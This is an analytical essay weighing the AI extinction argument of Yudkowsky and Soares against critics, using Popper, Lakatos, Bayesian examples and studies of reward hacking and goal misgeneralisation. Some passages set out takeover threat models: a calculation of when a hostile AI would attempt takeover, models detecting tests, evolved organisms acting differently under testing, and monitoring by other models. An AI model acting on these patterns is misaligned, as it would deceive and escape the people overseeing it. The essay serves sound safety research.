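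Fine control over parameters therefore gives developers close control over behaviour on the training examples, which is an advantage over evolution, but it doesn't guarantee how the system will behave on anything else. Sutton, who is not worried about extinction, agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares on this point. He told Patel that gradient descent finds a solution to the problems it has seen, but if several solutions exist, nothing in the algorithm makes it find one that generalises well. When networks do generalise well, he credits researchers who kept trying things until they got a good result.

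Pope answers that developers can add the missing examples. According to a summary of his post *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he argues that evolution could not punish a desire for ice cream because the ancestral environment had no ice cream, whereas developers can penalise unwanted behaviour. For example, they could add conversations in which flattery wins approval and mark the flattery as wrong. He also says AI systems will understand human values because training exposes them to those values directly. His first point is stronger, but it helps only with situations that developers can think of or encounter in time, and Yudkowsky and Soares believe there is only one chance to get this right with superintelligence. The reply about predicting drunk people applies to his second point, since a system can understand a value without sharing it.

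The analogy shows that an optimiser can produce a mind with goals other than the ones it selected for. The objection shows that gradient descent need not produce as large a mismatch as evolution did. The book makes the much stronger claim that it is "vanishingly unlikely" that a mature AI's preferences will match ours. AI Frontiers gives the reasoning that very few possible sets of drives would be good for people. But such a count gives a probability only if training is about equally likely to produce any of these sets, and developers put enormous effort into making some outcomes likelier than others. To reach the book's conclusion, we would need to know which goals gradient descent tends to produce among those that fit the training examples, and an analogy cannot establish that.

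Both sides agree that the details of the optimiser matter. Yudkowsky and Soares say that even if an AI's training environment were exactly like ours, gradient descent would not give the same results as natural selection. Artificial evolution and gradient descent are both general methods that improve with compute, so by their account two methods in the paradigm can produce minds with different values. They could still argue that divergence is common to both, because each method adjusts inner parameters blindly to get the required outward behaviour, and more than one set of goals can produce that behaviour. This is probably the most general form of their case for divergence. It covers most kinds of learning but not search with a written objective, and it shows only that divergence is possible.

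### Who would win

If a system is far more capable than humans and its goals conflict with ours, the method that produced it makes little difference to the outcome. The compute definition does contribute one advantage, because systems in the paradigm run on computers. Kraus lists the reasons Yudkowsky and Soares give for expecting humans to lose, including the speed of electronic switches, larger memories and the ability to make copies in minutes. According to AI Frontiers' summary of the book's fictional story, even an AI about as clever as a "moderately genius human" would outcompete us. But these are advantages of software in general, and people can copy an old expert system in minutes too.

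Kraus answers that intelligence is not the same as power. Laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap language models could read an AI system's memory and messages for signs of malice. Developing new weapons might require slow experiments. Billions of other capable AI agents might also oppose one that tried to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to steer those agents either, so they might cooperate with one another and leave humans out. That reply depends on divergence being widespread. If most AI systems were roughly on our side, one hostile system would face much stronger opposition, so doubts about divergence also weaken the case for defeat.

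### Two arguments that name no technique

An extinction argument could cover every kind of advanced AI by leaving out training. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, nearly does this. Its two premises are that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. The paper defines "extremely powerful" as having the capabilities needed to threaten our survival, which does not depend on how the systems were built.

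The three philosophers then describe four main stories of how humanity might survive. In a technical plateau, scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy us. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. In an alignment story, powerful systems have goals that give them no reason to destroy us. In an oversight story, some systems do have such a reason, but people reliably detect and disable them. Each story is a layer of safety, and humanity survives if any one of them holds.

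The risk is the probability that all four layers fail, which is found by multiplying together each layer's probability of failing given that the earlier ones have failed. If each layer has an even chance of holding, the risk is 1/16, or about 6 per cent. For four equally reliable layers to bring the risk below 1 per cent, each would need a probability of holding above 68 per cent. The arithmetic is sound, but the accuracy of the result depends on four guesses.

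For their first premise, Cappelen and colleagues cite scaling laws and the possibility that AI systems will improve other AI systems. They also say that superintelligence may be unnecessary, because millions of human-level systems in charge of the economy and weapons could be dangerous enough. They accept that language models may run out of data or never learn to plan. But they are considering a few thousand years, and a limit on language models matters much less over that time than over the next twenty years. Because the period is so long, their argument also covers AI systems other than language models, which the compute definition was supposed to make possible.

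Cappelen and colleagues differ most from the book in their account of alignment. They expect companies to employ AI workers whose goal is the company's success. Companies already compete, often in ways where one side's gain is another's loss, so an AI that served one group of people would conflict with others. This step does not require the AI's goal to differ from the one its makers intended, so the van program's one-line objective would not be a counterexample.

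They add that almost any goal requires scarce resources, and that an AI with harmless goals might still resist human attempts to control it. If a laboratory created an AI that had no interest in people and left the Earth, the laboratory would keep working until it had a system it could use. Only their last worry about alignment concerns a current technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate competing answers with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They doubt that this technique can prevent disaster in the long run.

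This argument depends on assumptions about society rather than training: that AI companies will keep competing, that governments will fail to agree on a lasting ban, and that resources will stay scarce enough to fight over. Each is plausible, but conflict does not usually end in destruction. Companies compete fiercely without killing each other's staff, partly because they are subject to laws, though a much stronger party could ignore those laws. Cappelen and colleagues themselves describe outcomes in which AI systems take control and leave people a kind of reserve, or in which people escape to other planets.

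Their conclusion is also broader than the book's. They count literal extinction, near-extinction and the loss of all meaningful choice as failures to survive. They don't count political control by AI if people keep a good deal of freedom in their own lives. So showing that AI will take control isn't enough to show that humanity will fail to survive.

Sutton bases his case for succession on four claims that he told Patel seem certain. First, no government or organisation represents all of humanity or can impose a single view of how to run the world. Second, researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works. Third, they will not stop at human-level intelligence. Fourth, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time. He concludes that AI or AI-augmented humans will inevitably succeed us.

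None of Sutton's steps refers to a technique. In his second step, he expects people to understand what they build, which is almost the opposite of the book's premise, since Yudkowsky and Soares fear a superintelligence that nobody understands. He doesn't say that the successors will have goals other than the intended ones, or that they will harm anyone. He accepts that some outcomes would be worse than others, but encourages people to think positively. He considers succession a major transition for the universe, and says humans can choose to regard the AI systems they design as their offspring.

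Patel accepted all four steps but objected to the optimism. He said that we would worry about handing power to the next generation if we expected them to be Nazis, even though they would be human. He wanted AI systems to have something like integrity. Sutton doubted that there are values everyone could agree on, but he said that change should be voluntary.

The last step in Sutton's argument is probably the weakest. Intelligence often helps people gain power, but Kraus's objections apply here too, and the most intelligent people do not run most countries. Even if the whole argument succeeds, it establishes who will hold power but not what they will do with it. Getting from succession to extinction requires a premise about the successors' goals, and the book's evidence for such a premise comes mainly from how people train today's AI systems.

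### What wider coverage costs

This pattern arises because adding systems to a class can shorten the list of properties that all its members share, but can never lengthen it. Language models share an origin in human text, an opaque network and training based on gradient descent. Adding AlphaZero removes human text from the list, then adding artificial evolution removes gradient descent, and adding the van program removes opacity. The remaining systems share only that each is a general method that improves with compute, and no conclusion about extinction follows from that. An extinction argument that covers the whole class therefore needs additional premises.

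A defender can reply that the argument concerns only the members of the class that become superintelligent, and that superintelligence implies further properties. A superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its actions and carry out long plans. If only learning can provide those predictions, the system may also be opaque. This reply recovers some of the lost properties, but they follow from the level of capability, so an argument could use them equally well without the compute definition.

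Wider coverage can still be worth the loss of certainty, because it also makes the condition in the thesis more likely to be met. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20 per cent chance that superintelligence will come from language models, and a 90 per cent chance that it would kill everyone if it did. That contributes 18 percentage points of risk. Suppose there is another 60 per cent chance that it will come from some other general method, and that the weaker shared premises justify only about a 37 per cent chance of extinction in that case. That contributes 22 points, for a total of 40. The broad argument can therefore matter more than the narrow one even when it supports less confidence about each system. Anyone who applied the 90 per cent figure to the whole class would get a risk of 72 per cent, nearly twice what the premises support.

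## Does a broader definition make the argument harder to test?

An argument that covers more kinds of AI can look harder to check against experience. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett and colleagues mainly criticize Yudkowsky and Soares's argument for being untestable. They want predictions about the weaker systems that come before a hostile superintelligence, and agree that asking to see the superintelligence itself would be unreasonable. They call a theory of deep learning that offers no such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable".

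Barnett and colleagues base their criticism on how Yudkowsky and Soares treat today's language models. Millions of people use these models every day, often in situations that never appeared in the training data, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its internal state, because its makers trained it until it behaved that way. Barnett and colleagues think this answer could be used to explain away anything. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody takes that idea seriously without specific evidence. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or predict that such capable systems would be so easy to make friendly, yet have always said afterwards that their theory was compatible with these developments.

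The cookie comparison leaves out selection. If the office fired everyone who didn't bring cookies, the cookies would be poor evidence of generosity, and training puts language models under similar selection. The poisoning theory would still be far-fetched, but only because we know from long experience that hardly any coworkers are murderers, whereas nobody has such experience with superintelligence.

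Before the book came out, Barnett had argued that people whose model of the world supports such sweeping claims should be able to use it to make new predictions about the period before the catastrophe. As far as he knew, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had made no major prediction about AI in twenty years that evidence later confirmed. In a published conversation, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether he had made any predictions, around 2008 to 2015, of what AI would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky could recall none in particular, and said his model of the future was not supposed to provide them except on rare occasions.

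### Published replies

Yudkowsky and Soares defend this lack of near-term predictions in "What if AI is developed only slowly", a page of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "Our predictions are about endpoints, not pathways," they write. For all they know, AI could become dangerous in six months, or the field could stall for six years until someone has an insight that takes another six years to mature.

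It can be reasonable to predict an endpoint without a pathway. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can predict the minute in which it will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is 1 in 2^60, or about one in a billion billion. Physicists can be this confident because they have measured the decay of enormous numbers of similar atoms. Barnett responds to such examples by saying he has seen no comparable reason to expect one particular outcome from AI. And people who can predict an endpoint can usually predict something along the way. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth may not know its color, but can say where it will be next month. So it is fair to ask Yudkowsky and Soares what their theory implies about the next few years, though not to expect them to predict everything that will happen.

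Another reply is that the argument rests on logic rather than observation. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues says there are good reasons to expect the dangerous behaviour only in very capable systems, so it is silly to object that nobody has seen it yet. The commenter is right that a valid argument doesn't need an experiment for each conclusion. But its premises need support, and those about goals and divergence are claims about what training does to real systems.

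In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point reply to Barnett and his co-authors, S.K. argues that no existing model could survive without people or take over, so a model that tried to destroy humanity would gain nothing by it. If so, the peaceful behavior that the critics cite against the theory is consistent with it, because the theory predicts that behavior. But nearly every rival theory predicts it too, so it cannot count as support.

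The objection that the thesis is untestable combines three complaints that need different answers: the thesis covers too many systems, nobody has settled exactly which systems it covers, and the decisive test is still in the future.

### Breadth

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific theory must conflict with some possible observations, and that it is more informative about the world the more of them it rules out. He compared the claim that all heavenly bodies with closed orbits move in circles to the claim that all planets do. A planet with an elliptical orbit would refute both claims, but a comet with an elliptical orbit would refute only the broader one, which is therefore easier to falsify.

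The extinction thesis works the same way. A narrow version might apply only to superintelligence built from language models, and a broad version to superintelligence built by any general method that improves with compute. One harmless superintelligence built from a language model would refute both versions, while one built from LeCun's world models or Sutton's agents would refute only the broad version. So breadth by itself makes the thesis easier to falsify, contrary to what the charge suggests.

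A claim that rules out more is also less likely to be true. If there are five kinds of superintelligence, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of being lethal if anyone builds it, the chance that all five are lethal is 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent. The real chances are probably not independent, because similar reasons apply to several kinds, but the claim that all five are lethal can never be more probable than the claim that a particular one is.

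*Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that the book's argument supports a different thesis from the one it states, namely that any AI orders of magnitude better than humans in every domain would have badly misaligned preferences and kill everyone. The review calls this thesis "much weaker" than the book's. In Popper's terms, it is stronger in one way, because it covers every technique. It is weaker in another, because it covers only AI vastly superior to us, so a system only slightly better than people could refute the book's stated thesis but not this one.

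Two details of the thesis's wording affect what a harmless superintelligence would prove. If the thesis says that everyone will "probably" die, as the sympathetic reviewer on LessWrong would prefer, one harmless system would make it less credible without refuting it. The thesis also has no deadline. If a superintelligence had behaved well for ten years, a defender could say that it was still waiting for a chance to act. Popper pointed out that no finite search can refute a claim that something exists somewhere, at some time. A prediction of catastrophe with no date has the same problem, so the thesis needs a time limit to be falsifiable even in principle.

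### An open boundary

A claim can be broad and still be clear about what it covers. "All swans are white" covers every swan on Earth, and we can identify a swan by its anatomy without looking at its color. If people decided that only white birds could count as swans, no bird could refute the claim, but we would also learn nothing about birds from it.

The phrase "anything remotely like current techniques" allows a similar move. If a laboratory in 2040 built a harmless superintelligence that learned about the world from video and pursued a goal its programmers wrote by hand, a defender of the thesis could say that the laboratory had abandoned current techniques. If the same system attacked people, the defender could point to its neural networks and count it as a confirmation. Popper allowed scientists to change a definition, but he insisted that this changes the theory, which they must then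 test again as if it were new.

The compute definition is an improvement here, because researchers can measure whether a method's results improve with compute without knowing whether the finished system is dangerous. Someone could still disqualify a harmless system by claiming that it relied on too much human knowledge, or that AI researchers wrote it by hand and their compute should not count. But a narrow definition can be just as vague, since people could also argue about whether a heavily modified transformer is still a transformer. A definition's breadth is therefore separate from its vagueness, and we can make it more precise without covering fewer systems.

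The book's other condition, that developers have "anything like the present understanding of AI", may be a bigger obstacle to testing its thesis. If a superintelligence turned out to be harmless, a defender could infer that its makers must have understood it better than anyone understands AI now. The thesis would then be close to the claim that people who don't know how to make a superintelligence safe will fail to make it safe. To avoid this, someone would have to measure the developers' understanding before learning how the system behaved, for example by asking them to predict its choices in new situations.

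Critics, too, can change what counts as evidence. The commenter who called the argument logical also complains that when an experiment produces worrying behaviour, people dismiss it as artificial, even though it was only meant to show that such behaviour is possible. To use this objection fairly, critics should say beforehand what kind of experiment they would not consider artificial.

### Before and after

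Even with a sharp boundary and a deadline, nobody can check the thesis directly today, because no superintelligence exists. Popper's standard is whether some observation could conflict with a theory in principle, so the thesis can meet it and still be untestable in practice. Broadening the thesis to cover more kinds of superintelligence adds possible counterexamples, but nobody can observe any of them yet.

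Yudkowsky and Soares think this delay is the central difficulty. They use "before" for the period when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist attempts to change its goals, and "after" for the period when it would succeed if it tried to kill us. Developers can test their methods only before, but the methods have to work after, on the first try. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they add that this holds however "empirical" the work on weaker systems feels, because researchers can never thoroughly test their techniques in the conditions that matter.

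If they are right, people could learn that the thesis was false by surviving a harmless superintelligence, but nobody would survive a lethal one to confirm that the thesis was true.

Barnett and colleagues question the sharp division into before and after. In their example, genetic engineering makes people smarter over many generations. The enhanced people might eventually be able to defeat everyone else, but others could notice and correct problems at many intermediate stages. Similarly, Microsoft is too powerful to control like a simple tool, yet it could not easily wipe out humanity. Barnett and colleagues expect AI systems to pass through this middle range, in which they can resist control in some circumstances but not others. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* also predicts no discrete "AGI moment".

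Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the supplement by comparing AI to captive dragons, which would burn their owners once fully grown, however slowly they grew. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so we have no idea whether slow growth would help anyone tame them. That is fair, but the comparison makes one point that doesn't depend on dragons. Even if capability rises gradually, there is still a first system that could win. When progress is gradual, though, the last systems that couldn't win may closely resemble the first ones that could, in which case tests on the weaker systems would be good evidence about the stronger ones.

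But even similar systems can behave differently on either side of the threshold. Suppose an AI with hostile goals values a successful takeover at 1 and a failed attempt at −4, because its developers would retrain it. If its chance of success is p, an attempt is worth p − 4(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.8. Suppose developers then release a series of such models whose chances of success are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. The first eight have nothing to gain by trying, so they behave well. The ninth attempts a takeover with a 90% chance of success, even though the increase in capability was no larger than the earlier ones.

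This example assumes that every model judges its chances correctly and is willing to wait. If some copies were overconfident or impatient, they would try and fail at much lower values of p, and the developers would learn that the models had hostile goals. So the usefulness of gradual progress depends partly on whether hostile systems make mistakes before they can win. The reviewer who objected to the book's stated thesis also suggests that people might notice serious misalignment before AI could cause extinction.

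A similar disagreement is about whether good behaviour would carry over into the period when mistakes are fatal. A participant in a discussion quoted under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* accepts that this period differs from the one before, but says the two may be alike in the respects that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. They think an argument this abstract cannot show whether the risk of failure is high or low. That seems right, although the machine usually works in Australia because nothing there gives it a reason to behave differently.

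In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds the good behaviour of current systems somewhat reassuring, even if it comes from "a complex tangle of strange alien drives". If such a tangle can already produce safe behaviour in situations outside the training data, he finds it plausible that a similar tangle could do so in more powerful systems. He accepts much of what Yudkowsky and Soares say about how strange these minds are, but does not think this makes them dangerous.

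The length of the middle period also matters. A commenter on *The Problem*, an account of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's position, thinks a takeover would be about a third as likely if there were three years to work on nearly human-level systems before they became obviously superintelligent. Kraus, in Lawfare, similarly lists what happens before the first superhuman system as one of three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares have not settled, and perhaps cannot.

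### Auxiliary assumptions

Nobody can test the thesis directly, so any test has to combine evidence from today's systems with an auxiliary assumption that connects them to superintelligence. For example, someone might assume that an AI with lethal goals would show signs of them while it was still weak. If weak systems show no such signs, either the thesis or the assumption could be wrong.

Scientists often face this choice. Newton's laws predict a planet's path only if astronomers also assume they know which other bodies are pulling on it. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and gave up the assumption that they knew every planet. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. Le Verrier later explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit by proposing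 another planet, Vulcan, but nobody confirmed that it existed. An astronomer who then said that Vulcan was invisible would have protected Newton's laws without predicting anything new. In 1915, Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a different theory of gravity.

In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1970) used this difference to judge revisions to theories. He thought scientists may protect a theory's central claims by changing the auxiliary assumptions around them. Such a change is progressive if it leads to new predictions and at least some of them come true, and degenerating if it only accommodates known facts.

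Yudkowsky and Soares say language models are friendly because training rewarded friendly behaviour, and S.K. adds that rebellion would be pointless for systems this weak. If both explanations are right, a model should behave worse in situations unlike those in training, when it has reason to think nobody is watching, or when harmful behaviour is more likely to succeed. If it is friendly for deeper reasons, its behaviour should change much less. The revision therefore leads to new predictions, and it could be progressive provided its defenders state them before anyone runs the tests.

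S.K. also says that the most advanced models probably know when someone is testing them. This may be true, and researchers can investigate it by measuring how well models distinguish tests from ordinary use. But if defenders of the argument explain every good result by saying the model recognized the test, without independent evidence that it did, then no good result can count against the claim that models have hostile goals, just as no failed search could count against an invisible Vulcan.

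A prediction also deserves little credit if other people already expected it. Another commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objects to praising Yudkowsky for predicting that AI systems would exploit flaws in their rewards. Researchers had already described this in 1998. Their simulated cyclist learned to ride in circles because it was rewarded for riding towards its goal but not penalized for riding away. Yudkowsky and Soares could still earn credit for a more specific prediction, such as which flaws will persist as systems become more capable.

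S.K. comes close to listing what would defeat their argument. Someone would have to show that extremely powerful AI is impossible, that developers can easily align it by testing weaker systems, or that alignment transfers easily from weak systems to strong ones. The list is incomplete, because the argument would also fail if the AI's goals were different from ours but not dangerous, or if humans could defend themselves. Still, it identifies the transfer of alignment as something to investigate. Researchers can study how well alignment survives each step from one generation of models to the next, although none of these steps is the one across the threshold.

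A broader definition makes the thesis more falsifiable in principle but harder to test in this indirect way. Testing a narrow thesis about language models requires assuming that weak language models resemble strong ones. Testing the broad thesis with language models also requires assuming that they resemble other general methods, which Byrnes denies for brain-like AI. A defender who rejects reassuring results from language models because either assumption fails must also reject alarming results for the same reason.

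### An example with invented numbers

We can use Bayes' theorem to show how much an observation should change someone's confidence in a theory. Let T be the theory that a superintelligence built by general, scalable methods would have lethal goals, and let F be the observation that a new model behaves in a friendly way throughout some agreed trial. Then

P(T | F) = P(F | T)·P(T) / [P(F | T)·P(T) + P(F | not T)·P(not T)]

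where P(F | T) is the probability of friendly behaviour if the theory is true. Suppose someone gives the theory a probability of 0.30 before the trial and thinks that friendly behaviour has a probability of 0.95 if the theory is false.

If the theory also makes friendly behaviour very likely, with a probability of 0.90, then the top of the fraction is 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27 and the bottom is 0.27 + 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.935. The result is 0.29, so friendly behaviour barely changes the theory's probability from its starting value of 0.30. The table gives the results for this and three other versions of the theory.

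| Probability of friendly behaviour if the theory is true | Confidence in the theory after friendly behaviour | Confidence after misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| 0.625 | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The version in the last row loses more than half its credibility if the model behaves well, but becomes the likely explanation if the model misbehaves. The version with a probability of 0.90 loses little credibility in the first case and gains less in the second. The version in the top row predicts the same behaviour as its rivals, so this trial can't change its credibility.

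The row with 0.625 represents doubt about whether evidence from one kind of AI carries over to another. Suppose there is an even chance that it does. If the evidence carries over, friendly behaviour has a probability of 0.30 assuming the theory is true. If it does not, the probability is 0.95 whether or not the theory is true. The average of 0.30 and 0.95 is 0.625. The doubt weakens evidence both for and against the theory.

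On these figures, Yudkowsky and Soares can consistently say that friendliness is weak evidence against their theory and misbehaviour is much stronger evidence for it. If the theory gives friendly behaviour a probability of 0.90, misbehaviour is twice as likely if the theory is true as if it is false, whereas friendly behaviour is only about 5 per cent less likely. But friendly behaviour is much more common, and each independent case slightly lowers the odds that the theory is true, so about 13 of them would cancel one case of misbehaviour. A million conversations with the same chatbot count as far fewer than a million independent results because they all reflect the same training, so most of the new information comes from new models and new kinds of situation.

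The size of these changes also depends on the rival theory. The book's supplement lists several cases of chatbots behaving badly, and argues that they fit a theory of "alien drives" much better than the theory that it is easy to make AIs nice. Barnett and colleagues respond with a third theory, that the models have picked up human drives, including bad ones. If this theory makes the same misbehaviour just as likely, the cases cannot help us choose between human and alien drives, even though they count against the theory that it is easy to make AIs nice.

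Rescuing a theory after the fact also distorts confidence in it. Suppose someone announces before the trial that the theory gives friendly behaviour a probability of 0.30. If the model misbehaves, this person's confidence in the theory rises to 0.86. If the model behaves well, the person says that the theory gave a probability of 0.90 all along, and their confidence drops only to 0.29 instead of 0.12. By the original figures, friendly behaviour had a 75.5 per cent chance, so the person's average confidence after the trial would be 0.755 × 0.29 + 0.245 × 0.86, or about 0.43. Anyone who expects a test to make them more confident on average should already be more confident, or is not treating it as a test.

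### The optimistic claim

Barnett and colleagues have their own theory, that developers can keep AI safe by releasing successive versions, observing problems and correcting them. They say that cars, planes and electricity became safer this way, and that language models became dramatically more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI kept fixing problems, not because it found a key solution to alignment. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* notes that they are not arguing against safety research, since they expect it to work.

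If this claim is supposed to hold for every kind of advanced AI, it is broad too, and one lethal superintelligence would refute it. The decisive test is as far off as it is for the pessimists' claim, because no developer has yet corrected a system capable of defeating humanity. The comparison with planes is limited, because a crash leaves most people alive to learn from it, and a lethal superintelligence might not.

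The history from GPT-1 to GPT-5 is weaker evidence for the optimistic claim than it looks, because pessimists could also expect weak models to become more controllable. Friendly behaviour is weak evidence against the pessimists for the same reason, since they expect that too. Suppose someone gives the optimistic claim a probability of 0.70, and thinks the probability that weak models would become more controllable is 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.90 if it is false. Seeing the improvement then raises the probability of the claim only to 0.71. It would rise to 0.88 if the pessimists had given that much improvement a probability of 0.30. GPT-1 was also trained only to continue text, so part of the improvement reflects a new aim rather than the correction of earlier mistakes.

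The optimistic claim can be defined just as loosely. If every new failure counts as a problem that developers will fix in the next version, then failures fit the claim as well as successes do. Suppose an optimist gives a serious new failure a probability of 0.6 and a pessimist gives it 0.7. Someone who thought the optimistic claim had a probability of 0.70 would lower it only to 0.67 after such a failure. S.K. objects to the claim by citing AI 2027, a fictional forecast in which a company improves its models step by step and its researchers fail to notice that one of them has become misaligned, because they can no longer read its reasoning. A story cannot show how likely this is, but it does describe one way that repeated correction could seem to be working until it was too late.

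Barnett and colleagues do make one prediction that people could check sooner, which is that the most plausible future risks are those with direct precedents in existing systems, such as flattering users or exploiting flaws in a reward. A serious failure of a new kind in a more capable model would count against this prediction, as long as they had said beforehand how different from existing failures it would have to be. They could also predict that a correction made in one generation of models will still hold in the next, even though the newer models will be better at finding ways around it.

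## Do the predicted failures appear across different kinds of AI method?

The failures that Barnett and colleagues treat as precedents for future risks occurred mostly in language models. If the danger comes from general methods and compute, related failures should also appear in systems that were never trained on human text, and they should grow or shrink in some regular way as compute increases.

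Researchers have studied two such failures. In reward hacking, or specification gaming, a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not want. In goal misgeneralisation, the designers reward the right thing, but the system learns to pursue something else that was correlated with it during training. Both are relevant to the premise that an AI's goals will diverge from the intended ones.

### Exploited objectives in evolutionary search

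An evolutionary algorithm copies candidate designs with random changes, scores each copy with a formula called a fitness function, and breeds the next generation from the best, without needing gradient descent. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of how such algorithms surprise the people who run them. In one, from 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them on their average speed over ten seconds, hoping they would learn to walk. Instead, they evolved to be tall and rigid and picked up speed by falling over.

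Another account describes GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolving changes to the code and counting how many tests each version passes. The tests for a sorting program checked only whether the output was in order, so GenProg made the program return an empty list, which counts as sorted. In a different experiment, one candidate program deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the scoring procedure then gave every candidate full marks.

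Charles Ofria's experiment comes closest to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear. He wanted to stop a population of digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and removed it if it outpaced its parent. Replication rates still rose, because the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the test inputs. When Ofria made the test inputs resemble ordinary ones, the organisms began sometimes skipping the tasks that sped up their replication, so some passed the test and replicated faster afterwards. He solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent. The organisms had no concept of a test or of Ofria, so selection alone was enough to make them behave differently under testing.

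Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions for what they called a "greatest hits" collection, so it doesn't show how common such behaviour is. The anecdotes do show that a system can exploit flaws in its objective without human text or gradient descent. Researchers could usually patch a flaw once they noticed it, but some flaws were hard to anticipate because the missing condition was so obvious that nobody thought to write it down. For example, one evolved design for an optical system met every formal requirement but included a lens more than 20 metres thick.

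### Correct rewards and wrong goals

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained neural networks to play simple video games. In CoinRun, the agent earns a reward only by reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end. It still dodged enemies and obstacles, so its abilities carried over to the new levels, but its apparent goal of reaching the coin did not.

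In a second game, the agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. Offered a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. In a third, the agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. Keys were scarce in training. When they were plentiful, the agent routinely gathered all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. This resembles the evolution analogy, in which people came to want things that had once been useful for something else.

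Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level would go for a coin anywhere. But in one of Langosco's mazes, the agent kept relying on location until the region where its target could appear was quite large. These results support Pope's argument that developers can add the missing examples, provided they know which examples are missing.

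This failure can look like partial success if we consider only the agent's success rate. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent reached the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive.

A search program with a written objective, like the delivery van's route planner, cannot fail in this way, so the experiments support the divergence premise for only some of the methods that the compute definition covers. They also give little reason to think that the learned goals were coherent. In CoinRun, the part of the network that chose actions and the part that predicted rewards learned to rely on different substitutes for the coin.

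### What happens as optimisation increases

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game. They varied the size of the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In one traffic task, they wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks steered a car onto a busy highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because most cars were already on the highway and didn't have to slow down, but the people in the stopped car couldn't finish their commute.

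Performance on the true objective fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size. A developer who extrapolated from smaller networks would have had little warning. But a flawed reward can still be good enough, and the other four caused no such drop. In the Atari game, Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks also did better on the game's real score.

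Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect more precisely in language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then optimise another model's answers against its scores. Because human judgments are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy models on its preferences. This let them raise the proxy score and measure how the gold score changed.

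They did this by search and by reinforcement learning. Their search method, best-of-n, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the model that writes them. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the resulting answers have moved from the model's original ones. The gold score R then follows

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

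where α and β are constants that they fitted to the data. For best-of-n, the divergence equals log n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1.0 when the method chooses the best of about 150 answers. Choosing the best of 60,000 lowers it to about 0.66, although the proxy score has gone up. In both formulas, R is zero for the original model.

Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. A later paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. These results are the best evidence that the same failure affects search and learning predictably. But in Gao's experiments both methods optimised against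 a learned neural network, so the results do not show that search fails in the same way when the objective is written by hand.

These results also do not show that more compute makes the problem worse wherever developers use it. More optimisation against a fixed proxy eventually lowered the gold score, but larger reward models and more preference data raised it. When the model that writes the answers grew from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters, the gap between proxy and gold scores barely changed.

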